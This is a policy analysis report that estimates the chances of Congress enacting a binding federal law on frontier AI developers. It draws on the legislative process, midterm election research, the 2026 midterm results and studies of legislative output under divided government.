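# Divided government and the odds of a binding federal law on frontier AI

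## What would count as a binding federal AI law, and the votes it needs

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. People who work on AI policy call these systems frontier models and the companies frontier developers. Legislators usually define these categories by company revenue or by the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

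No federal statute yet sets safety rules specifically for frontier developers. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework by July 2026, leaving the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses.

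How likely is Congress to pass a binding law on frontier developers in 2027 or 2028? How likely is it to pass one under the president and Congress that take office in January 2029?

The odds depend a good deal on what counts as a binding law. Passing a statute with "artificial intelligence" in its title is close to routine, while creating a licensing agency is much rarer.

### The event

In this report, a binding frontier statute is a federal law that places at least one enforceable duty, such as testing, reporting or a safety plan, specifically on developers of the most capable AI models. A duty is enforceable if ignoring it can lead to a fine, a government order or a court judgment. The statute must also be a public law, meaning that it has completed the whole constitutional process and has a public law number, so anyone can check whether and when it was enacted.

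The form of the legislation does not matter. Two pages in an annual defense bill count as much as a freestanding act. So does a chapter on frontier developers in a broad AI law, or a duty that expires after five years. A privacy or product liability law that covers every software company does not count, even though it would bind OpenAI.

Laws that delegate to an agency are harder to classify, because Congress often states a duty and leaves the agency to fill in the details. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models but let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which companies and models the rule covers. Such a law would count as binding from the day of enactment, because the statute itself requires the switch and sets the fines. A law that only invited the agency to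 consider writing rules would not count as binding.

In September 2026, senators were discussing an intermediate option that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) calls this a "duty of care." The duty would be enforceable, and so count as binding, if developers that refused the request or failed to take the steps faced a penalty or a court order.

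### Four near misses

Voluntary agreements fall outside the definition. In June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A company can decline to take part, or leave after joining, without breaking the law.

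Executive orders do not count either, even strict ones, because they can draw only on powers that the Constitution or earlier statutes already give the president, and a president can revoke them at any time. Order 14409 is not strict, and one clause rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. President Biden's order of October 2023 was stricter. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

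The hardest case for this exclusion dates from June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reported. The government had in effect briefly taken a frontier model off the market, which is more than most proposed statutes would do. The controls still do not count, because the department used authority it already had, and the estimate concerns whether Congress will create new duties.

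A law that only preempts state laws, meaning that it displaces them, also does not count as a binding federal AI law. It would impose no duties on developers and would leave them with fewer binding duties than before. The executive branch can also try to weaken state AI laws without Congress. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

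Many bills combine preemption with federal duties, and those count as binding. The FRONTIER Act would impose reporting rules while barring states from adding their own on the same matters. The Senate draft of September 2026 would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act instead promise a federal minimum that states may exceed, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Because of preemption, a statute can count as binding and still leave a developer in California under looser rules than it faced before, so the odds of a binding law differ from the odds of a stricter one.

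The last exclusion is laws about other AI problems. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is a public law with real penalties, but it concerns intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, and binds the people who post them and the platforms that host them. Export controls on AI chips bind those who sell and ship the hardware. Either kind of law may affect frontier developers a great deal without requiring them to test, report or plan anything.

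### Three strengths of statute

Laws that meet the definition can still differ greatly in what they let the government do. A single probability would hide those differences, so the estimates use a three-level scale.

Strength 1 is disclosure and incident reporting. The developer must publish a safety plan, describe the capabilities and risks of each new model, and tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over it. Officials can punish a developer for failing to disclose, for making false statements and, in some versions, for not following its own plan. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day under the reporting section of the FRONTIER Act. Officials cannot block the release of a model for being too dangerous if the developer has described it truthfully.

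Strength 2 is mandatory independent testing with power to order corrections. Someone other than the developer, perhaps a government laboratory or a licensed private auditor, tests the model, and an authority can order the developer to fix any problems found. A law needs both parts to reach strength 2. An audit that leads only to a published report, with no power to order changes, is a more credible form of disclosure and stays at strength 1.

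Strength 3 is the power to block or halt a model, either by requiring a license before release or by issuing an emergency order against a model already in development or use. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model for 90 days at a time under a final order. The Lieu–Moran bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

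A statute takes the strength of its strongest power. This keeps the arithmetic simple, because the categories nest:

P(any binding statute) ≥ P(strength 2 or 3) ≥ P(strength 3)

The rule is crude in that it assigns strength 3 both to a full licensing system and to a law that consists almost entirely of reporting duties, plus one narrow emergency clause. Any figure for strength 3 is therefore an upper limit on the figure for licensing alone.

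### The path of a bill

All of these statutes would normally have to clear the same stages. The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan advice, cautions in its *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that many bills do not follow the textbook order. The vote thresholds vary much less than the order does.

| Stage | Rule | Votes with every seat filled and everyone voting |
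|---|---|---|
| Committee | Majority of the committee | Depends on its size |
| House passage, ordinary route | Majority of those voting | 218 of 435 |
| House passage, fast route | Two-thirds of those voting | 290 of 435 |
| Senate cloture | Three-fifths of all senators | 60 of 100 |
| Senate passage | Majority of those voting | 51, or 50 plus the vice president |
| Agreement on one text | Majority in each chamber, sometimes after another cloture vote | 218 and 51, with 60 for cloture |
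| Veto override | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber | 290 and 67 |

Bills start in committee, and most go no further, because each committee receives far more than it can handle and its chair decides which ones to take up. If the chair takes up a bill, members debate amendments at a meeting called a markup and then vote on sending the result to the full chamber. A bill that clears committee may still not reach the floor. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

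In the House, leaders of the majority party largely control what comes to the floor. Most bills that get a vote go through a fast procedure called "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote to pass. A more contested bill goes through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee proposes terms of debate, and the House then adopts the terms and passes the bill, each by majority vote. A united majority party can pass a bill this way without any votes from the other party.

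The Senate has no equivalent. Its rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on a bill, so opponents can hold one up by refusing to let debate close, which is a filibuster. The remedy is cloture: sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate normally votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration follow before a final vote by simple majority. Most bills are open to at least two filibusters, one on the motion to take the bill up and another on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. In practice, then, the number to remember for the Senate is 60. (Budget reconciliation gets around it, but only for measures about spending, taxes and debt.)

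Both chambers must then agree on identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the text the first one sent. If it does not, the two can trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which each chamber must approve without changes. The compromise can face another filibuster in the Senate.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after receiving it. It becomes law if the president signs it or does nothing in that time while Congress remains in session. A veto sends the bill back to the chamber where it started. If two-thirds of the members voting there pass it again, it goes to the other chamber for the same vote; if they do not, the bill dies without a vote in the other chamber (Congressional Research Service, *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate*, 2026).

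An override needs two-thirds of those who vote, so absences reduce the number of votes required, whereas cloture needs three-fifths of all sitting senators, present or not. With ten senators absent, an override would take 60 votes in the Senate, the same as cloture.

With full attendance, a bill needs the votes of 218 representatives and, in most cases, 60 senators to become law with the president's consent. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A veto therefore adds 72 votes to the requirement in the House but only seven in the Senate, where most bills already need 60. Forty-one senators can stop most bills by denying cloture, and either 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto.

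### Divided government and the two-year clock

Elections change who casts the votes and who can veto a bill, but these thresholds stay the same. Under unified government, one party holds the presidency, the House and the Senate. Under divided government, the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber.

The effects of divided government depend on whether the opposition holds one chamber of Congress or both. If it holds one, each party can block the other's bills in Congress, and few contested bills reach the president. If it holds both, it chooses what comes to a vote, and the president's allies have to rely on the filibuster and the veto. Unified government removes the conflict between a hostile Congress and the president's veto, but a governing party with fewer than 60 Senate seats still needs some minority votes to overcome a filibuster.

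A bill also has limited time, because it can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduces it. Each Congress runs from January 3 of one odd-numbered year to January 3 of the next. After that, a sponsor must start again with a new bill number, a new committee referral and new votes. A Senate bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would have overseen frontier models, expired with the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024). The FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), was introduced in the 119th Congress and will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless it becomes law first.

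The 120th Congress then sits until January 3, 2029, and the 121st until January 2031. The working deadline in each is somewhat earlier, because if Congress adjourns for good before the president's ten days to act on a bill run out, the president can kill the bill by not signing it. Congress cannot override this pocket veto, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* describes along with the ordinary kind. In 2029, the new Congress convenes on January 3 but the new president takes office on January 20, so any bill passed in those seventeen days would go to the outgoing president.

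## Why midterm elections tend to divide the government

Halfway through each presidential term, Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The president is not on the ballot, but the president's party nearly always loses seats, a tendency known as midterm loss. In November 2026 Republicans lost enough seats to turn a unified government into a divided one.

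### The record since 1934

Brookings' *Losses by the President's Party in Midterm Elections, 1862* (2024) lists the seat changes at each midterm since the Civil War. The president's party lost House seats in 20 of the 23 midterms from 1934 to 2022. The average change was a loss of 27 seats, though few elections came near that figure. The party lost more than 40 seats nine times and fewer than 20 eight times. The losses ranged from four seats in 1962, under John F. Kennedy, to 72 in 1938, under Franklin Roosevelt.

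The exceptions are gains of nine seats in 1934, four in 1998 and eight in 2002. In 1934 Roosevelt was two years into the New Deal. In 1998 House Republicans were moving to impeach Bill Clinton, and in 2002 much of the country was still rallying behind George W. Bush after the attacks of September 11. Clinton and Bush were both popular, but popularity does not guarantee a gain. Gallup points out that Republicans lost many seats in 1958 and 1974, although majorities approved of Dwight Eisenhower and Gerald Ford.

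The pattern is less consistent in the Senate, where the president's party lost seats in 15 of the 23 midterms, gained seats in seven and had no net change in 1998. Its average loss was 3.4 seats.

A party can lose seats and keep its majority. The president's party held both chambers going into 14 of these midterms and lost at least one chamber in seven of them. This happened to only two of the nine unified governments before 1990, but to all five since then and to a sixth in 2026.

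| Midterm that ended unified control | President | House seats | Senate seats | Chambers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Truman | −55 | −12 | Both |
| 1954 | Eisenhower | −18 | −1 | Both |
| 1994 | Clinton | −54 | −8 | Both |
| 2006 | G. W. Bush | −30 | −6 | Both |
| 2010 | Obama | −64 | −6 | House |
| 2018 | Trump | −42 | +1 | House |
| 2022 | Biden | −9 | +1 | House |
| 2026 | Trump | −45 to −47 | −9 | Both |

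The change has more to do with thinner majorities than with heavier losses. Democrats lost 72 seats in 1938 and still held the House comfortably, because they had started with more than 330. In 2022 they lost control of the House by losing just nine seats.

### Competing explanations

Angus Campbell attributed the midterm losses of the president's party to turnout. A presidential race draws in people who follow politics only loosely, and they tend to favor the winner and the winner's party further down the ballot. Two years later many of them stay home, and the committed partisans who still vote produce a result close to the normal balance between the parties. If this "surge and decline" theory is right, House results should be steadier at midterms than in presidential years, and the largest losses should follow the largest victories. Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm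 elections* cites two cases that fit, the landslides of Roosevelt in 1936 and Lyndon Johnson in 1964, both of which preceded heavy losses.

Campbell's theory leaves little room for what a president does in office. Tufte (1975), in *Determinants of the Outcomes of Midterm Congressional Elections*, instead treated the midterm as a referendum on the president's performance. The outcome in Tufte's model is the national House vote for the president's party, measured against that party's average in the previous eight elections:

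Vote gain or loss (points) = −11.08 + 0.133 × approval (%) + 0.035 × yearly change in real disposable income per person ($)

In Tufte's equation, a 10-point increase in presidential approval is associated with 1.3 more points of the vote for the president's party, and an extra $100 of income (in 1958 dollars) is associated with 3.5 more points. The equation accounts for 91% of the variation across the eight midterms from 1938 to 1970, excluding wartime 1942. Two weeks before the 1974 midterm, Tufte released a forecast that Republicans would win 39.2% of the vote, and they won 41.1%.

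Tufte estimated the three numbers in his equation from only eight elections, but the equation predicts a loss even in ordinary conditions. If half the public approves of the president and incomes are flat, it predicts that the president's party will fall 4.4 points short of its usual vote.

Another possibility is that some voters want the parties to restrain each other. Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal developed this theory, known as "balancing." People whose views lie between the two parties may get policies closer to their own when the parties share power. In a presidential year they have to guess who will win the White House, but by the midterm they know, and they can pull policy back toward the center by voting for the other party. Balancing therefore predicts losses for the president's party even when the president is popular and the economy is good.

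Erikson (1988) argued more broadly, in *The Puzzle of Midterm Loss*, that voters impose a "presidential penalty" on a party simply because it holds the presidency. Balancing could produce such a penalty, but so could higher turnout among discontented people than among contented ones.

### Testing the explanations

Erikson compared the theories by plotting the Democratic House vote at each midterm against the Democratic House vote two years earlier. Under surge and decline, the points should lie near a flat line, because midterms return to normal whatever happened before. Under a presidential penalty, they should form two parallel sloping lines, a lower one for midterms under Democratic presidents and a higher one for those under Republicans. The eleven midterms from 1946 to 1986 formed two such lines, almost nine percentage points apart. When Erikson went back to 1902, doubling the number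 of elections, he found the same pattern with a smaller gap of 7.5 points.

Other figures in Erikson's paper count against the rival theories. In the postwar decades, the standard deviation of the House vote was 4.9 points at midterms and 2.4 in presidential years, whereas surge and decline implies more variation in presidential years. The referendum theory does not easily explain the size of the midterm penalty. By the estimates Erikson used, 50 extra points of presidential approval would add 4.3 points to the vote for the president's party, and income growth of 6% in a year would add another 4.2. Even that implausible combination would not quite cancel a nine-point penalty.

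Presidential approval can still explain why some losses are larger than others, which was Tufte's question. The role of the economy is less certain. *What predicts midterm election results?* (Grossmann, 2026) discusses Carlos Algara's work on 80 years of "generic ballot" polls, which ask people which party they will support for the House without naming candidates. Algara finds that presidential approval and the ideological direction of public opinion predict the vote, and that economic conditions don't improve the prediction once those two are taken into account.

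National totals provide only one midterm result every four years, so later researchers used more detailed data. Levitt (1994), in *An Empirical Test of Competing Explanations for the Midterm Gap*, followed individual House districts over time. He found that the punishment of the president's party and the absence of the president's "coattails" (the lift a winning candidate gives others on the ticket) were both important causes of the midterm gap, and that the economy was a somewhat smaller one, so Erikson was probably too quick to dismiss coattails.

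*An Econometric Evaluation of Competing Explanations for the Midterm Gap* (Knight, 2017) uses surveys of individual voters to compare three explanations: a presidential penalty, surge and decline in turnout, and a return of voters' ideology toward its average. Knight models both whether people vote and whom they support in presidential and House races, so simulations can separate changes in who turns out from changes in how people vote. All three factors contributed substantially to the midterm gap, and the presidential penalty contributed most.

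The reason voters impose the penalty is harder to establish. In *Balancing, Generic Polls and Midterm Congressional Elections*, Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien (2010) found that polls early in a midterm year point to an ordinary result, after which preferences almost always move toward the party out of the White House. Presidential approval shows no matching decline, so they favor the explanation that voters are balancing the president's party over the explanation that the midterm is a referendum on the president. Their regression predicts the midterm vote from the polls and the president's party. The blog post *Survey Statistics* explains that the effect of the president's party shrinks when the polls are taken closer to election day, which means that late polls already include most of the penalty.

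*Coordination and Policy Moderation at Midterm* (Mebane and Sekhon, 2002) found a smaller role for balancing in surveys from six midterms between 1978 and 1998. It found that voters respond strategically once they know who won the presidency, but that this response alone cannot explain the size of the swings. Centrists may also use a midterm vote to express dissatisfaction, a motive that *Voice and Balancing in US Congressional Elections* (Weber, 2021) separates from the wish to strengthen the opposition. Although Erikson co-wrote the 2010 paper, he called balancing theory controversial in a note included in *the 2018 midterms* (Gelman, 2018). The midterm penalty is much better supported by evidence than any single motive for it.

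### The 2026 result

Democrats won at least 260 House seats in November 2026, a gain of 45. Two Louisiana runoffs, still undecided in early December, could raise the total to 262. Republicans, who had won 220 seats in 2024, fell to between 173 and 175. Democrats led the national House vote by about 14 points, the widest margin for either party since 1974. In the Senate, they took nine Republican seats and lost none of their own. In the 120th Congress, the Democratic caucus will have 56 senators, including two independents, and Republicans will have 44 seats.

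Erikson's 1988 paper also includes an equation for House seats, which makes it possible to check how unusual this was:

Democratic share of seats after the midterm (%) = 19.10 + 0.76 × Democratic share after the last presidential election (%) − 11.42 if the president is a Democrat

Democrats won 215 of 435 seats in 2024, or 49.4%. With a Republican president the last term drops out:

19.10 + 0.76 × 49.4 ≈ 56.7%, or about 246 seats

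The equation therefore predicts a gain of 31 seats, 14 to 16 fewer than Democrats won. The difference is well within the equation's standard error of 5.72 percentage points, or about 25 seats. Erikson fitted the equation to elections through 1986, and it includes no information about Donald Trump's popularity, the economy or the war with Iran. If the president had been a Democrat, it would have predicted about 197 seats for Democrats.

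Polls explain some of the remaining gap. In *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House*, Abramowitz estimated in April 2025 that Republicans would lose about 13 House seats if the parties were tied on the generic ballot, and 2.6 more for each point of Democratic lead. *The math behind a Democratic wave* (Axios, 2026) put that lead at roughly six points in early September 2026, which implies a loss of about 29 seats. Under the model, the actual loss corresponds to a lead of 12 or 13 points. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-October found Democrats ahead by 12, but the model calls for an average of polls.

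The Democratic lead had been only 1.5 points when Abramowitz published the forecast, so opinion moved toward the opposition, much as Bafumi and colleagues would expect. But Trump's approval had also fallen, to 31% in the October poll. We would expect a large Democratic gain whether voters were balancing against the president's party or judging the president's performance, so the election does little to show which explanation is right.

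Forecasters generally expected a smaller Democratic win. In August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* gave Democrats a median of 230 House seats (range 211 to 253) and 51 Senate seats (range 47 to 55). Democrats won more seats in each chamber than the top of its forecast range.

### What redistricting changed

States normally redraw House districts once a decade, after the census. Trump urged Republican-led states to do it early, before the 2026 election, and several Democratic-led states responded with new maps. Axios put the net Republican advantage at roughly nine seats. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) estimated a Republican advantage of seven or eight seats, largely from redistricting.

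Democrats would probably have won fewer seats under the old maps than the nearly 270 that adding those seats back would suggest. A party that draws itself extra districts has to spread its voters more thinly, which makes more of its seats vulnerable when opinion turns against it. Axios warned in September that some of the new Republican seats depended on the 2026 electorate looking much like that of 2024. Texas Republicans designed their map to gain five seats, but Democrats gained one there. In North Carolina, Republicans aimed for one more seat, but Democrats gained seven. California's Democratic map was meant to add five Democratic seats and added exactly five.

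The size of their 2024 victories also gave Republicans some protection. According to Brookings' *GOP midterm prospects darken as Trump approval falls*, 90% of House Republicans had won by at least 10 points, and Democrats would need a swing well above 10 points to match their gains of 2018. The swing was about 17 points. New maps may have reduced the Democratic majority, but Democrats still won at least 42 seats more than the 218 they needed.

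### Why the Senate is less predictable

Senators serve six-year terms, staggered so that only about a third of seats come up at each election. A president's party may have to defend many vulnerable seats or hardly any, depending on which states are voting and who won them six years earlier. In 2018 and 2022, the president's party lost the House but made a net gain in the Senate.

Abramowitz's equations reflect this difference. The generic ballot and the number of seats the president's party is defending explain more than 80% of the variation in House seat changes since the Second World War, but only a little over two-thirds of the variation in Senate seat changes. For each additional seat it has to defend, the president's party loses another 0.83 of a seat in the Senate, compared with 0.54 in the House.

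Republicans were defending 22 of the 35 Senate seats up in 2026. Given those numbers, Abramowitz's Senate equation predicts that they would lose about five seats if the generic ballot were tied, plus another 0.36 of a seat for each point of Democratic lead. With a 12-point lead, the predicted loss is nine seats, which is how many Republicans lost.

Abramowitz had good reason to advise caution about the Senate forecast. Maine was the only state Kamala Harris had carried in 2024 where a Republican seat was at stake. In 2022, 34 of 35 Senate races had gone to the party that won the state in the previous presidential election. Abramowitz thought Democrats would probably need a national lead of close to 10 points to gain even four seats. Ultimately, eight of the nine seats Democrats gained were in states Trump had carried, seven of them by double digits.

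The Senate equation has missed by several seats in some years, so one accurate result does not show that it is dependable. It predicted a one-seat loss for Kennedy's Democrats in 1962, when by Abramowitz's count they gained four, and a five-seat loss for Republicans in 1990, when they lost one.

### What a forecaster can use

The midterm pattern helps predict control of the House well before any campaign begins. Just after the 2024 election, Erikson's equation would have predicted 246 Democratic seats in 2026. If the equation's errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a Democratic majority was a little under nine in ten. The same reasoning suggests that a party winning unified control in 2028 would probably lose at least one chamber in 2030.

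Margins are much harder to predict, and they matter for any bill the president opposes. After the 2026 election, Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed for cloture. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives. An ordinary midterm wave could easily have left them several senators further from both thresholds.

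The size of a midterm victory also says little about which laws voters want. Tufte cites Donald Stokes and Warren Miller's study of the 1958 midterm, which found that voters were not responding to the parties' legislative records. In 2026 a backlash against AI development contributed to the Democratic gains, but majorities in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll named the cost of living as their top issue. A voter who wanted to restrain Trump could vote for a Democrat without having a view on testing or licensing frontier models.

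## Whether divided government passes fewer major laws

From January 2027, Democrats will decide what comes to a vote in both chambers of Congress, and a Republican president will decide what to sign. Political scientists long assumed that this arrangement produces few important laws. Their reasoning, as Jones sets out in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (2001), was that the House, the Senate and the president must all agree on a bill, which is less likely when different parties control them. For a long time they had few modern cases to test this on. Binder notes in *Polarized We Govern?* (2014) that divided government existed 14% of the time from 1897 to 1954, but two-thirds of the time from 1955 to 1990.

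Research since 1991 suggests that divided government reduces the number of the most important laws by about a quarter and has no clear effect on lesser ones. The reduction is almost entirely in bills that the president opposes.

### Counting landmark laws

The modern debate starts with Mayhew's *Divided We Govern*, published in 1991 and updated in 2005. Mayhew examined whether Congress passes fewer important laws, meaning innovative and consequential ones, when the parties share power. He compiled his list of important laws in two "sweeps". Sweep One drew on judgments made at the time, chiefly the year-end reviews of Congress in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Sweep Two drew on later books and articles by policy specialists. A law made the list if it appeared in either sweep.

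Mayhew found 267 important laws in the 22 Congresses from 1947 to 1990. A table in Edwards, Barrett and Peake's *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (1997) breaks his list down by Congress, so one can calculate averages for different periods.

| Period | Important laws per Congress, unified government | Important laws per Congress, divided government |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1960 | 9.0 (3 Congresses) | 8.0 (4) |
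| 1961–1976 | 16.5 (4) | 18.5 (4) |
| 1977–1990 | 11.0 (2) | 9.2 (5) |
| Whole period | 12.8 (9) | 11.7 (13) |

The overall gap is about one law per Congress, which is small given that individual Congresses produced between 5 and 22. Richard Nixon, facing Democratic majorities, signed or had to accept 22 important laws in 1969–70, as many as Lyndon Johnson got in 1965–66 from one of the most productive Congresses of the century. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat with Democratic majorities, got 12 and 10 from his two Congresses. Mayhew concluded that party control makes little difference to how much major legislation passes, and that the public mood and the point in a president's term matter more.

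He left out defense policy, routine spending bills and short extensions of existing laws, so a duty on frontier AI developers inside an annual defense bill might well never have made his list. His count also doesn't measure how long a law was delayed or how much it was weakened. James Sundquist, a longtime critic of divided government, asked whether the Clean Air Act of 1990 should count as a success, since it came after a 13-year impasse, most of it under divided control.

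Sean Kelly challenged the coding rule in *Divided We Govern? A Reassessment* (1993). Kelly counted only laws that both sweeps had picked out, reasoning that a truly important law should look important both at the time and later. On this stricter list, unified governments passed significantly more major laws. The earlier finding was not very secure, since it reversed when the definition of "important" changed, and for several years it was unclear whose definition to trust.

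### Why the two sweeps disagree

Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, worked out where the disagreement came from, starting with a statistical problem. The number of important laws rose through the 1960s and fell after the mid-1970s, so comparing the averages for divided and unified government partly measures which years happened to have divided government. They fitted a curve to the rise and fall, then estimated the effect of party control after accounting for that trend.

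Unified governments passed about three more Sweep One laws per Congress than divided governments did, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. They passed about two fewer of the laws that only Sweep Two had picked up, such as the Gun Control Act of 1968, which commentators at the time had not treated as a landmark. Mayhew had added the two groups together, so these opposite effects canceled out.

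Howell and colleagues suspect that the reverse effect comes from how policy historians choose which laws to write about, and they prefer judgments made at the time. That preference is sensible for studying politics, but those judgments may also be biased, because journalists could be more willing to call a law historic when a new president and a supportive Congress have made it their top priority.

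They then widened the study to all 17,663 public laws enacted from 1945 to 1994 and sorted them into four groups by importance. The table gives the effect of divided government on each group, with 95% ranges calculated from the paper's coefficients and standard errors.

| Group of laws | Estimated effect of divided government | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A: landmark | 24% fewer | 39% fewer to 6% fewer |
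| B: major but not landmark | 14% fewer | 38% fewer to 20% more |
| C: ordinary | 8% fewer | 27% fewer to 16% more |
| D: minor and commemorative | 97 more per Congress | 12 more to 183 more |

The paper reports that divided government reduces the number of landmark laws by 28%, or "about 30%" in the abstract, but its model implies a fall of about 24%. The model uses the logarithm of the number of laws, so its coefficient of 0.281 for unified government means that divided government multiplies the count by e^(−0.281), or about 0.755. The published figure appears to come from reading 0.281 directly as a percentage. The error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which rests on only 25 Congresses.

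Howell and colleagues found no significant effect of divided government on Group B laws, but the range of their estimate is easily wide enough to include a drop as large as the one for landmark laws. People nonetheless often cite the study as evidence that divided government doesn't reduce the number of Group B laws. The uncertainty matters here because a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents would more likely fall in Group B or C than among the landmark laws.

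Congress started packing more policy into fewer, larger bills after 1980, when divided government was also common, but this cannot account for most of the drop in landmark laws under divided government. When Howell and colleagues excluded the later years from their analysis of the Sweep One laws, the estimated drop shrank only from 3.1 laws per Congress to 2.6.

They were less able to rule out dilution. A bill that would have been a landmark under unified government might still pass under divided government, but in a weaker form that falls into a lower group. If that happens often, the 24% reflects weaker laws as well as fewer laws. On the three-level scale for frontier statutes, this would mean that divided government reduces the chance of licensing or mandatory testing more than it reduces the chance of any binding law.

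In the study's model, the predicted number of landmark laws under unified government rises from 5.8 in 1945–46 to 13.3 in 1973–74. That increase of 7.5 laws, which the study does not try to explain, is twice the largest effect it attributes to divided government.

### Counting the bills that failed

All these studies count laws that passed, so a Congress that enacts ten major laws out of twelve serious proposals gets the same count as one that enacts ten out of forty. To see whether divided government blocks legislation, a researcher also needs some measure of what Congress could have passed.

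Edwards and colleagues compiled a list of important bills that failed. They searched the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly record of legislation, and found more than 2,000 failed bills from 1947 to 1992 that deserved a closer look. They kept a bill if they judged that it would have been important had it passed, and if either a committee or subcommittee had held hearings on it or the lack of hearings reflected a real policy dispute. This left 638 bills, and presidents had taken a position on 519 of them. They then combined these with the important laws from Mayhew's list.

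| | Unified government | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Share of important bills the president opposed | 12% | 37% |
| Failure rate when the president opposed the bill | 92% | 94% |
| Failure rate when the president supported the bill | 54% | 52% |
| Bills that failed for each one that passed | 1.70 | 2.47 |

The middle rows barely differ between the columns. Whichever party runs Congress, bills the president opposes nearly always fail, and bills the president supports fail about half the time. But the president has more bills to oppose under divided government, because an opposition majority can put forward bills that the president's own party would never have brought up. Most of these bills fail. In a regression that controlled for the budget, the national mood and the stage of the president's term, divided government added 6.7 failed bills per Congress among those the president opposed.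 It had no significant effect on the number of failures among bills the president supported.

The bottom row also comes from a regression, and describes Congresses with a balanced budget outside the first two years of a presidency. Its figures imply a passage rate of 37% (1 ÷ 2.70) under unified government and 29% (1 ÷ 3.47) under divided government. The rate is therefore 22% lower under divided government, close to the 24% drop in landmark laws. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both depend on similar judgments about which laws were important, but they measure different things and could easily have differed.

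The historical cases also closely resemble the coming Congress. All but one of the divided governments in the study had a Republican president, and in ten of those Congresses Democrats held both chambers, as they will in 2027. Presidents opposed 155 important bills in those ten Congresses, and seven became law, all after Congress overrode a veto. Ronald Reagan's last two years are perhaps the closest parallel, since he was a second-term Republican whose party had just lost the Senate in a midterm. Congress passed 12 important laws in 1987–88, about the average for the period, including three over Reagan's veto. Reagan blocked another 22 important bills.

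Seven out of 155 is a discouraging record, but it exaggerates how final a president's opposition is. For bills that passed, Edwards and colleagues counted a president's willingness to sign as support. A president who attacked a bill for a year, won some changes and then signed it without enthusiasm would be recorded as supporting it. The figures are therefore much better evidence about bills that a president opposes to the end than about bills that a president opposes at the start.

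The set of bills these studies count can also change under divided government. An opposition majority may hold hearings on a bill it knows will fail, to make the president veto something popular, and each such bill makes divided government look more obstructive. But *Governing through Gridlock*, which compares the bills introduced in state legislatures over 117 years, found that legislators under divided control shift their efforts to less contentious proposals. If some ambitious bills are never introduced, they aren't counted as failures, and the failure rate understates what divided government prevents.

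### Gridlock as a share of the agenda

Sarah Binder avoided relying on Congress's own activity by taking the agenda from outside. She used the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times*. If the paper ran at least four editorials about a legislative issue during a Congress, she counted the issue as salient. She then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on it by the end of that Congress:

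Gridlock score = salient issues left unresolved ÷ all salient issues

In her original analysis of 1947 to 2000, unified government reduced gridlock, while polarized parties and disagreement between the House and Senate increased it. Democrats will hold both chambers in 2027, which should reduce disagreement between them.

When Binder extended the scores to 2012, she found that gridlock had generally risen over time. The score reached 71% in 2011–12, which roughly tied 1999–2000 for the worst of the postwar period. The best score of the most recent decade in the data was 34%, in 2001–02. Both came under divided government, although Republicans had unified control for the first few months of 2001. Gridlock was lower in 2001–02 than in 2009–10, when Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the White House and briefly had 60 Senate votes.

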